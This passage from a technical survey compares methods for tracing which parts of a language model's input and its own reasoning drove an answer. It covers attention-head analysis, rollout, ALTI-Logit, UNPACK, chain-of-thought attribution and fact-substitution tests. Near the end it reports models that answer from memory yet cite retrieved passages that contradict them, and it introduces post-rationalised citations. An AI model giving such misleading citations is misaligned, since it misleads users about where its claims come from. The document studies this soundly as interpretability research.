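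*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) similarly describes heads in later layers that use one piece of information to find a position and then fetch different information from it. In the football question, "shortest" may direct a head towards "21" rather than "27" in this way. Removing "shortest" and rescoring the answer would detect this influence, but the attention weights of the head that reads "21" would not.

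### Other heads can take over

A head may attend to the right position and contribute to the answer, yet removing it may change little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer while a model recalls a fact makes another attention layer contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens. It compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when the head was removed. If a hypothetical head contributed 2.0 and removing it lowered the logit by only 0.8, later parts of the model made up the other 1.2. The model compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but usually only partly.

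In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. This suggests that some heads began attending to "Sally" only because others had stopped.

A small effect from ablating a head doesn't show that the head did nothing in the original run, because other components may have compensated for its removal. One head's weights also don't show every route the information could have taken. *The Hydra Effect* discusses whether the responsible component is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates after ablation. The intact run is the relevant one for explaining an output the model has already written, but the backups also matter for predicting what an edited model would write. Compensation between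 heads is different from duplication between sources, and source ablation is less vulnerable to it than head ablation. Several heads may depend on the same sentence, and deleting that sentence removes it for all of them.

### Attention rollout

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to correct for mixing by following the attention weights back through the layers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues state in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) that rollout assumes each position's vector is a weighted average of the vectors from the layer below. Under this assumption, multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives each input token's share of a later vector.

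For example, take three positions and two layers, with one set of weights per layer. In layer 2, the last position's weights are (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so position 2 looks like the main source. But in layer 1, position 2 had weights of 0.8 on position 1 and 0.2 on itself, while the last position attended only to itself. Each position also keeps its old vector through the residual stream, and the usual convention gives this path half the weight. Averaging the attention weights with this residual path gives:

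| Reading position | Share from position 1 | Share from position 2 | Share from position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2, layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Position 3, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 3, layer 2 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The last position gets a share of 0.025 directly from position 1 and another 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through position 2. The full result is (0.205, 0.27, 0.525), so position 1's share has risen from 0.05 to 0.205 and position 2's has fallen from 0.90 to 0.27.

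The half weight for the residual path is an assumption, and the ranking depends on it. Without the residual path, the result would be (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), and position 1 would rank first instead of last. In a real model, the balance between attention and the residual stream varies by layer and position.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors, which can greatly distort the result when there are attention sinks. For example, if every later position gives half of its attention to the first token in each of 12 layers, rollout assigns 97% of the credit to that token. It also leaves out the MLP layers. Because rollout takes the attention weights as given, it doesn't credit the second "Bob" for changing a query.

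### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues propose, corrects for the value vectors but still treats the attention weights as given. For each layer, it calculates how much each position's vector adds to the target's logit through attention. It then divides that amount among the input tokens mixed into the vector:

$$\text{score}_s = \sum_l \sum_j \Delta^{l}_{j}\, M^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

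Here $\Delta^{l}_{j}$ is the contribution of position $j$ to the logit in layer $l$, and $M^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector that enters that layer at position $j$. Like rollout, ALTI computes these shares by multiplying matrices, but it builds the matrices from the vectors that attention adds, not just from the attention weights. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

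Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammatical choices, where a rule identifies the word that should decide the answer. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model should prefer "has" to "have" because the subject is "report". They ranked the earlier words by their contribution to this preference and averaged the reciprocal of the deciding word's rank, so second place counts as 0.5. ALTI-Logit consistently scored higher than methods that delete words or use gradients. They also found that in GPT-2 XL the deciding words contributed less when the model chose the wrong form.

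The same calculation without any correction for mixing did about equally well overall. ALTI-Logit's advantage was clearest in subject–verb agreement and where the deciding word was far from the verb, which fits Tigges and colleagues' finding about distance. But matching a grammatical rule is only indirect evidence of what the model used. Deleting "report" also leaves broken text, which may be part of why deletion scored lower. ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the MLP layers' contributions to the logit among the tokens, so its token scores don't explain the whole prediction.

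### UNPACK

Chen and colleagues' UNPACK includes the MLP layers and the reasons for a head's choice of position. It starts with each component's contribution to the target's logit, which the paper calls credit, and traces it backwards. If a head has credit $I$, position $s$ receives

$$I_s = I\,\frac{\alpha_s\, \langle U_s, d\rangle}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, \langle U_k, d\rangle}$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the attention weight, $U_s$ is the vector available at that position after the output matrix, and $d$ is the direction being explained. At the output, $d$ points towards the target token. In deeper layers it is the vector that the attention layer wrote. A lower limit on the size of the denominator keeps the shares from growing out of control when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

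UNPACK then divides each position's credit equally among the components that built the value there, those that built the key there, and those that built the query at the position the head attends from. For an MLP layer, credit passes through the individual neurons to whatever activated them. The procedure repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens, so the second "Bob" can receive credit for influencing where the Name Movers attend. However, the equal split between keys, queries and values is a convention with no basis in the model. The paper reports stable results across the settings it tried, but the size of a token's score still depends partly on this choice.

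To check the routes, Chen and colleagues compared them with Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit on 100 prompts. In each case they started from the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads that fed them, leaving out layer 0:

| Connection in the circuit | Branch | Found in | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate Token heads to S-Inhibition heads | Value | 95% | 1 |
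| Induction heads to S-Inhibition heads | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous Token heads to Induction heads | Key | 98% | 3 |

On the key branch of the same Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. UNPACK therefore separates the branches as the earlier intervention experiments that established the circuit did. Some ranks get worse when the ranking includes layer 0, whose credit is high on every prompt.

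A second test compared the strength of connections with the damage from cutting them. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlations within each layer were between 0.72 and 0.96. The test measured the effect of the cuts on ordinary text in general, not whether UNPACK finds the source of one answer.

The test closest to source attribution measured the deletion gap, in units of probability, on 300 sentences. The gap averaged 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and −0.001 for a random ranking. Information Flow Routes, an older method that passes only positive shares backwards, reached 0.084. UNPACK's extra detail about routes therefore barely improved the ranking of tokens. Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK measures contribution to the computation that took place, and that a large contribution need not be causally necessary.

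### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests a route by blocking it. It uses the same kind of masking as source removal, but only for chosen heads at a chosen reading position, so other heads and positions can still attend to the source.

The layer at which attention is blocked matters because information mixes across positions. In the rollout example, blocking the last position's read of position 1 in layer 2 would cut only the direct route, which accounts for 0.025 of position 1's 0.205 share. The rest has already moved to position 2, and stopping it would also require blocking position 2's read of position 1 in layer 1. A knockout with no effect can therefore mean that the information had already left the source.

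*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used knockout on a vision-language model that has to read a letter from an image. Information about where to look, which the paper calls a pointer, first reaches the text token for a shape. Sixteen "relay heads" then carry it to a colon, where the model uses it to read the letter. Blocking these heads from reading the text left the model's answer unchanged in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the same number of random heads in the same layers.

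In the reverse test, they altered the pointer at the shape token and then let only the relay heads read the original values. The original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than the knockout alone, which might have damaged the heads in some other way. The last attended position would be misleading here because the letter comes from the image, but the text determines which letter the model reads.

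### Explaining a head's choice of position

Knockout shows that a read mattered, but not why the head attended there. Decomposing the match score can help explain why. The score is the dot product of two vectors, one from the reading position and one from the position being read, and each vector is a sum of contributions from earlier components. Expanding the product gives one term for each pair of components, one from each position.

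The number of terms is enormous, so Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, look for a small set that explains where a head attends. They use singular value decomposition to divide the head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions, assuming that the head communicates through a few of them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers theoretical and experimental support for this assumption when a model represents features as directions. Franco and Crovella then compare the score at one position with the average score at the others, and look for the fewest directions and components that explain the difference. They also found signals that make heads attend to sinks.

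Comparing scores with an average is only a rough substitute for softmax. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used the attention weight itself instead of this comparison, in a method called ACC++. They use integrated gradients to rank each component's signal in each direction by its effect on the weight, then subtract the strongest signals one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that produced those signals gives a circuit for a single prompt. On the "Alice and Bob" task in Gemma-2 2B, the circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections.

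Franco and colleagues report that these circuits overlap well with ones other researchers found by patching, and that removing some of the signals often changed the model's performance on the task. These checks matter because the method selects signals whose subtraction lowers the attention weight, which guarantees that they affect attention. In an automatic test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a usable description in words, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ explains where heads attended but doesn't trace what they copied from those positions.

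Kamath and colleagues break the match score down by feature. Features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each vector with a few active components. They used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two agree, and others when they don't. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the query of these heads, the first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Both groups attend to the same position, so knowing that a head attended there wouldn't tell us which answer it supported.

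The evidence comes from a few prompts. The method also explains each match score separately, but a position's weight depends on the scores of competing positions too, and finding the features that lowered those scores still requires manual inspection. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to the option marked as correct, and that moving the mark changed the answer. They couldn't fully trace how the model had determined which option was correct, because the autoencoder failed to describe parts of the vectors, which obscured the earlier inputs.

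## How is influence traced through text the model has already generated?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of their input. Suppose the question is "A shop has 6 shelves with 7 jars on each. How many jars are there?" The model writes "6 × 7 = 42" and then "The answer is 42". Deleting the question and scoring the final "42" again with teacher forcing would understate the question's influence, because the model can still copy the number from its reasoning. To use invented numbers for illustration, the probability of "42" might fall from 0.99 to 0.97, a drop of only 0.02 in log-probability, even though the model would almost never have arrived at 42 without the question.

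### Direct and total effects

The drop of 0.02 is the question's direct effect on the answer, meaning its effect while the text in between stays fixed. The total effect also includes the effect of any change to that text. To measure it, we delete the question and let the model write new reasoning and a new answer many times. If the model answers 42 in 98% of attempts with the question and 1% without it, the total effect is 4.6 in log-probability.

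The direct effect is the right measure for checking whether an answer follows from the reasoning above it, while the total effect is the right one for finding what determined the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured direct effects when they tested AT2 with reasoning among the sources, because they kept the rest of the text fixed.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task and used AttnLRP to attribute its final answer to the prompt and the model's own reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%, as we should expect if the score reflects direct effects. But the ranking among prompt tokens also got worse. The top 10% of prompt tokens included 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, and less than 10% when it reasoned first.

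### AttriCoT: all the direct effects from one set of runs

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the direct effect of every part of a prompt and response on every later part. Their method, AttriCoT, works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into $S$ units, such as sentences, and the response into $T$ units, including the answer.
2. Delete one unit at a time, as in leave-one-out, and each time record the log-probability of every remaining response unit, averaged over its tokens.
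3. For each response unit $y_t$, fit a linear model that predicts its average log-probability from which earlier units are present:

$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the score of prompt unit $x_s$ for target $y_t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the score of an earlier response unit $y_\tau$. Wei and colleagues call the set of equations a structural causal model because each equation describes how a unit depends on those before it.

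As with leave-one-out, the same set of runs works for every target. A single pass with the third sentence missing shows the effect on every later sentence. A prompt of 6 units and a response of 144 contain 11,160 pairs in which the earlier unit could affect the later one. AttriCoT scores them all in 150 passes, plus one over the full text.

The linear model adds little in this default version because each run deletes a single unit, so a fit without the optional LASSO penalty reproduces the leave-one-out scores exactly. AttriCoT therefore underrates duplicated information, which is common in reasoning that restates its own results. The AttriCoT-2x variant adds an equal number of runs with two random units missing, but with 150 units these would cover only about 1% of the possible pairs.

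AttriCoT should find that the jar question strongly affects "6 × 7 = 42" and that this line strongly affects the answer. It doesn't combine the two links into one score for the question's influence on the answer.

### How AttriCoT compares with masking and prompting

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets and four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each response unit, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measured the area under the curve of log-probability drops. The alternatives included asking a language model to rank the units and a method that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues introduced in *Thought Anchors* (2025). That method masks one sentence at a time from all later tokens and uses KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions shift in each later sentence.

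The table shows AttriCoT's lead in area over the better version of masking and over the best prompting result. Each lead is given as a range across the four models.

| Dataset | Lead over masking | Lead over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3% to 19% | 41% to 131% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 10% to 17% | 46% to 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 9% to 16% | 48% to 114% |
| GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science) | 12% to 21% | 40% to 118% |
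| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −0.2% to 4% | 31% to 107% |

AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of the 20 combinations, and doubling the number of runs improved its area by about 1% at most. However, the test removes units and measures the log-probability of the written text, which is also how AttriCoT computes its scores. Masking uses a different intervention and measure. AttriCoT's leads over masking are small enough that this difference could explain them. Its leads over prompting are much larger, so asking a model which sentences mattered seems to be a poor substitute for removing them.

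Wei and colleagues also tried a version on GSM8K that needs less computation. It blocks attention to a unit in only one layer and estimates the output from there. This version reached 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's area.

By these scores, the prompt's relative importance was high for the first few response units, fell, and then typically rose again to a peak between 50% and 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking an answer against the question, but they haven't tested this.

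### Resampling measures total effects

Bogdan and colleagues measured the total effect of each reasoning sentence by having the model regenerate the rest of the response. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 10 maths problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. They cut the response just before a sentence and generated 100 continuations through to a final answer. They selected the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. The KL divergence between the two distributions of answers is the sentence's counterfactual importance.

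This method replaces a sentence with others the model might have written in its place, rather than simply removing it, so a calculation the model would soon have made anyway scores low. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher on average than calculations. An older approach forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, and by that measure calculations mattered most.

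One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply at this sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

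The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling at every sentence of such a response takes more than 14,000 continuations, while AttriCoT takes about 150 passes and generates no text.

### How far do masking, attention and resampling agree?

Resampling can also measure the total effect of one sentence on a later one, by counting how often a sentence similar in meaning to the later one still appears when the earlier one is resampled. Bogdan and colleagues compared these total effects with the direct effects measured by masking. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 over the 20 responses, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry indirect effects. They consider this agreement substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, the correlations are too low for us to rank sentences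 by total effect using their direct effects. Masking also gives the model unusual inputs, which may account for some of the disagreement.

They also looked for receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they calculated the average attention weight that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then identified receiver heads by the kurtosis of these averages, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. The heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. Disabling receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads.

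The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But random heads already correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Plans, expressions of doubt and sentences in which the model checked its work again scored high. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its total effect on later sentences. Attention also depends on a sentence's position in the response, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge as a confounder. Without generating any text, researchers can use receiver heads to find kinds of sentence to examine, but the heads are a weak guide to which sentence mattered.

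### CAGE adds up all the paths

Another way to avoid resampling is to combine direct scores along each path from the prompt to the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this with CAGE, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. CAGE takes the direct scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales each generated unit's incoming scores to sum to one. The influence of a path is the product of the scores along it.

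Suppose the jar question also contains the irrelevant sentence "The shop opened in 1998", and the rescaled scores are as follows (invented numbers):

| Generated unit | Score from the jar sentence | Score from the 1998 sentence | Score from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 × 7 = 42" | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| "The answer is 42" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Direct scores alone put the 1998 sentence ahead, by 0.03 to 0.02. But the jar sentence also gets 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 through the reasoning, for a total of 0.875, and the 1998 sentence gets a total of 0.125. For longer responses, CAGE puts all the direct scores in a matrix $A$ and computes

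$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each power of $A$ covers paths with one more step. The series ends because no unit can depend on later text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods, four Llama and Qwen models and three datasets. CAGE improved on direct scores in all 120 removal comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the table. The gains varied widely. For Qwen3-8B on MoreHopQA, where questions need several steps of reasoning, CAGE reduced the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) from 0.305 to 0.230 with removal-based scores, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with scores that multiply attention by integrated gradients.

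CAGE rescales the incoming scores to sum to one, which assumes that each generated unit came entirely from earlier text. If the model recalls a formula from its weights, CAGE still divides all the credit for it among earlier sentences. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence can never count against the answer. Walker and Ewetz tested these choices on 100 MoreHopQA inputs with removal-based scores. On Qwen3-8B, removing the rescaling raised the area from 0.186 to 0.212, and also allowing negative scores raised it to 0.214. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAGE without rescaling was no better than direct scores on this measure.

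### FlashTrace follows one step back

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, first scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, gives each one the weight it has just received, and scores the earlier tokens again. With one such extra step, the setting they use in their experiments, the prompt's scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

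where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores from the two steps, and $\rho$ is the share of the first step's score that fell on the reasoning. If the reasoning takes 90% each time, the prompt gets 10% from the first step and 9% from the second. The other 81% stays on the reasoning, and FlashTrace discards it. The final ranking is therefore reliable only if this credit would have gone to much the same prompt tokens.

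To check this approximation, Pan and colleagues traced every reasoning token separately on MoreHopQA. This gave a deletion area of 0.116, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7. FlashTrace saves time by summing a source's attention weights over the whole target before multiplying the sum by the source's value vector. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it finished in under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes.

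FlashTrace's local score is the amount by which a vector inside the model would shrink without the source's contribution. Pan and colleagues say this measures how much information is passed on, not a direct causal effect, and they rely on removal tests to show that it predicts causal importance. But those tests score the reasoning and the answer together, while FlashTrace traces influence back from the answer. A prompt word that influenced only a digression in the reasoning would therefore count as important in the tests.

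### Tracing an answer back to an image

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, trace influence through the text generated by models that reason about images. In one example, the evidence is a police officer's cap, and the reasoning refers to it with words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

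Their method, VTRACE, sums over paths as CAGE does, but it divides all the scores by the largest one instead of making each token's incoming scores sum to one. It also multiplies a path of $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is a constant the researchers choose. This assumes that influence changes at the same rate with every step, whatever the tokens are. The choice of $\gamma$ can matter a great deal because there are so many paths, with 1,024 between a source and a target that have 10 tokens between them.

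Text tokens tend to get higher scores than image patches, so VTRACE rescales the two groups. It masks the image, the text and then both, and measures how much the response's log-probability falls each time. It then uses Shapley values to divide the effect between image and text. Only the balance between the two groups therefore comes from an intervention, not the ranking within each group.

VTRACE had an average deletion area of 0.187 over six benchmarks when the test removed both text and image patches. The area was 0.273 without the indirect paths, so including those paths improved the ranking. The test scored the whole response, as the FlashTrace test did.

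### Explaining the whole response instead

If we want to explain the reasoning as well as the answer, we don't need to multiply scores from one piece of text to the next. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole response fixed, replaces all the source tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, and measures the change in the response's log-probability. The jar question gets credit for making "6 × 7 = 42" more likely, even though it has little direct effect on the final "42".

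DeltaTrace works backwards through the model to divide this change among the source tokens. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point, but DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs, which avoids the plain gradient's underestimate when the model is already confident. The scores can be negative, and they sum to the measured change. When attention weights and value vectors both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, so the individual scores still depend on this convention.

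On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a smaller deletion area than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks. It also found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the planted evidence on all six needle-in-a-haystack tasks. Part of its advantage in the deletion test may come from explaining the same quantity that the test measures, the probability of the whole response. That quantity is a drawback for someone who cares only about the answer, because thousands of reasoning tokens can outweigh a one-word answer in the total. Restricting the target to the answer would bring back the original problem of treating the reasoning as fixed.

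### When a strong path has no total effect

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all assume that if a source affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer, the source affects the answer in proportion to both. This can fail when a sentence carries more than one piece of information. Suppose the prompt includes the statement that the shop belongs to Sara, and the model writes "Sara's shop has 6 × 7 = 42 jars". If half of that sentence's score comes from the statement about Sara, and the answer takes 0.9 of its score from the sentence, the statement gets 0.45. But the answer would still be 42 if the shop belonged to Anna. Scoring tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the vector at one token can also hold several pieces of information.

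The assumption also fails when the model could have reached the answer another way. Suppose the prompt includes the hint "Use multiplication". The hint makes the line "6 × 7 = 42" more likely, and that line makes the answer more likely, so the path from the hint to the answer gets a high score. Without the hint, the model might add 7 six times and still answer 42, in which case the hint has no total effect on the answer. The removal tests in all three papers score the original response, so they can't detect this error. Detecting it would require generating the reasoning again without the hint.

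## Does a causal effect show where the content came from?

Text that changes an answer without supplying its content, like "shortest" in the football question, can have a larger effect than the text that supplies it. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", an instruction to answer in capital letters, and a question about the capital. In this example, with invented numbers, the model answers "PARIS" with probability 0.99. Removing the instruction lowers the probability of that exact answer to 0.01, while removing the sentence about France lowers it to 0.90. The drops in log-probability are 4.6 and 0.1, so leave-one-out ranks the instruction far above the only text that names the city. These scores correctly measure influence but don't show where "Paris" came from.

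The small drop from deleting the sentence doesn't mean that the model ignored it, because the model's memory can supply the same information, just as a second copy of the sentence can. To find out whether the model relies on the passage or its memory, we need a prompt in which the two lead to different answers.

### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Abbas and colleagues create such a prompt by value substitution:

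1. Find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. Skip the case if the value is also in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, label the claim "contextual". If it repeats the original value, label it "parametric" (from memory). If it gives neither, make no decision.

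In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. In another, the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model answered 1037, the original date, and cited two of them.

Deletion and substitution can disagree when the model already knows the fact. Consider two hypothetical models that both know the Seljuk date, again with invented numbers:

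| Passages in the prompt | Model A's probability of "1037" | Model B's probability of "1037" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, giving 1037 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Deleted | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edited to give 1866 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Deletion gives the same small drop for both models, but substitution distinguishes them because A follows the passages and B answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that deletion removes support for every possible value at once, whereas substitution forces a choice between two.

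### How often cited claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied this test to five sizes of Qwen2.5 and to Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset with five retrieved passages each. They then checked whether cheaper methods could identify the claims from memory without a second answer. The last three columns give the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Decided claims | From memory | Support check | Leave-one-out | Disputed token, with and without context |
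|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The share of claims that come from memory mostly rises with model size within the Qwen family, but Llama-3.1-8B has a higher share than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. On the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, close to the figure for claims from context. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory or from context.

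The support check used a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and its results were at chance for every language model tested. Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is inevitable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain the result here. The substitution had removed the original value from every passage, so a claim from memory contradicted its own citation, and an accurate checker should have detected that. On Qwen2.5-7B, the checker instead rated the claims from memory as slightly better supported. Three other checkers did no better overall. The experiment shows that these checkers fail to detect a changed date, which is a different weakness from the one Abbas and colleagues describe.

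Leave-one-out did somewhat better than chance, but ContextCite, with 64 ablations per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 0.51. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller report a similar failure in *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, which is still in progress. They trained a model on some segments of text, kept others for the prompt, and found that attribution scores separated the two kinds at a near-random level. But their prompts mixed both kinds, so the model could have read even the segments it had trained on from the prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that a document's presence in the training data doesn't establish that the model answered from memory.

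The best signal, in the last column, averaged 0.79. It compares the model's next-token distribution at the disputed value with and without the retrieved passages. If the model already gives "1037" a high probability without the passages, adding them changes the distribution little, and the claim is more likely to be from memory. The same comparison averaged over a whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, probably because only one of a dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value.

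The values behind the average fall from 0.88 to 0.70 down the column, so the signal is weakest on the model that answers from memory most often. They also depend on knowing which token to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Even with the right token, the signal isn't accurate enough for flagging doubtful citations if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case. Flagging is then worthwhile only when more than half of the flagged claims are from memory, and the highest share on any model was 45%. It can be worthwhile if misses are worse. With misses weighted five times as heavily as false alarms, flagging 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims reduced the weighted total of errors by 46%.

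### What the rates depend on

The measured share from memory depends on how far the false value is from the true one. Abbas and colleagues normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, so they describe the quantity as resistance to contradicting evidence rather than provenance in general. The 2-to-5-year shift comes closest to measuring provenance, but they tested it on only two models.

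Passage titles caused a larger error. An earlier version of the test edited a passage's text but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that read "2016" from the title was then counted as answering from memory. Once Abbas and colleagues edited titles too, and discarded cases where the question contained the value, the measured rate of answering from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Example answers in the prompt also affected Qwen2.5-7B's rate, which was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four.

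Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the manipulated values as suspect. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year 2029 from the passages and added that the dates seemed unusually high. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, its answer included both values and an objection to the source. The table counts these cases as contextual because the answer asserts the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human annotators disagreed with the labels mainly on such cases, which they tended to call parametric.

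The test also covers only numbers, and it left 19% to 24% of records undecided. It found only four claims from memory in one other dataset and three in another, too few to support a conclusion about methods for detecting such claims.

### Knowing a fact is different from using it

Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value for 220 claims and couldn't for 205. Substitution labelled 29 claims in the first group (13.2%) and six in the second (2.9%) as parametric, so an answer from memory was more than four times as likely when the model already knew the value. But the model followed the edited passages on the other 191 claims whose values it knew. Among the 220 known values, the best signal's AUROC was only 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

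The six claims in the second group are odd because the model kept giving values that it hadn't produced on its own. The passages may have affected the output by prompting the model to recall these values, without being their source. The labels may also be wrong, since the procedure matches strings and once found "1982" inside "1982-83".

Substitution has a related problem. If the date in the passages is changed to 1866 and the model answers 1866, its answer depends on the date in the passages. But with the original passages, memory and context both gave 1037, so the experiment doesn't show whether memory also contributed.

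### Where the citation itself comes from

A model can answer from memory and then separately choose a passage to cite, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalisation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model either a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant one, and copied internal vectors between the two runs to see which vectors controlled whether a citation followed the answer.

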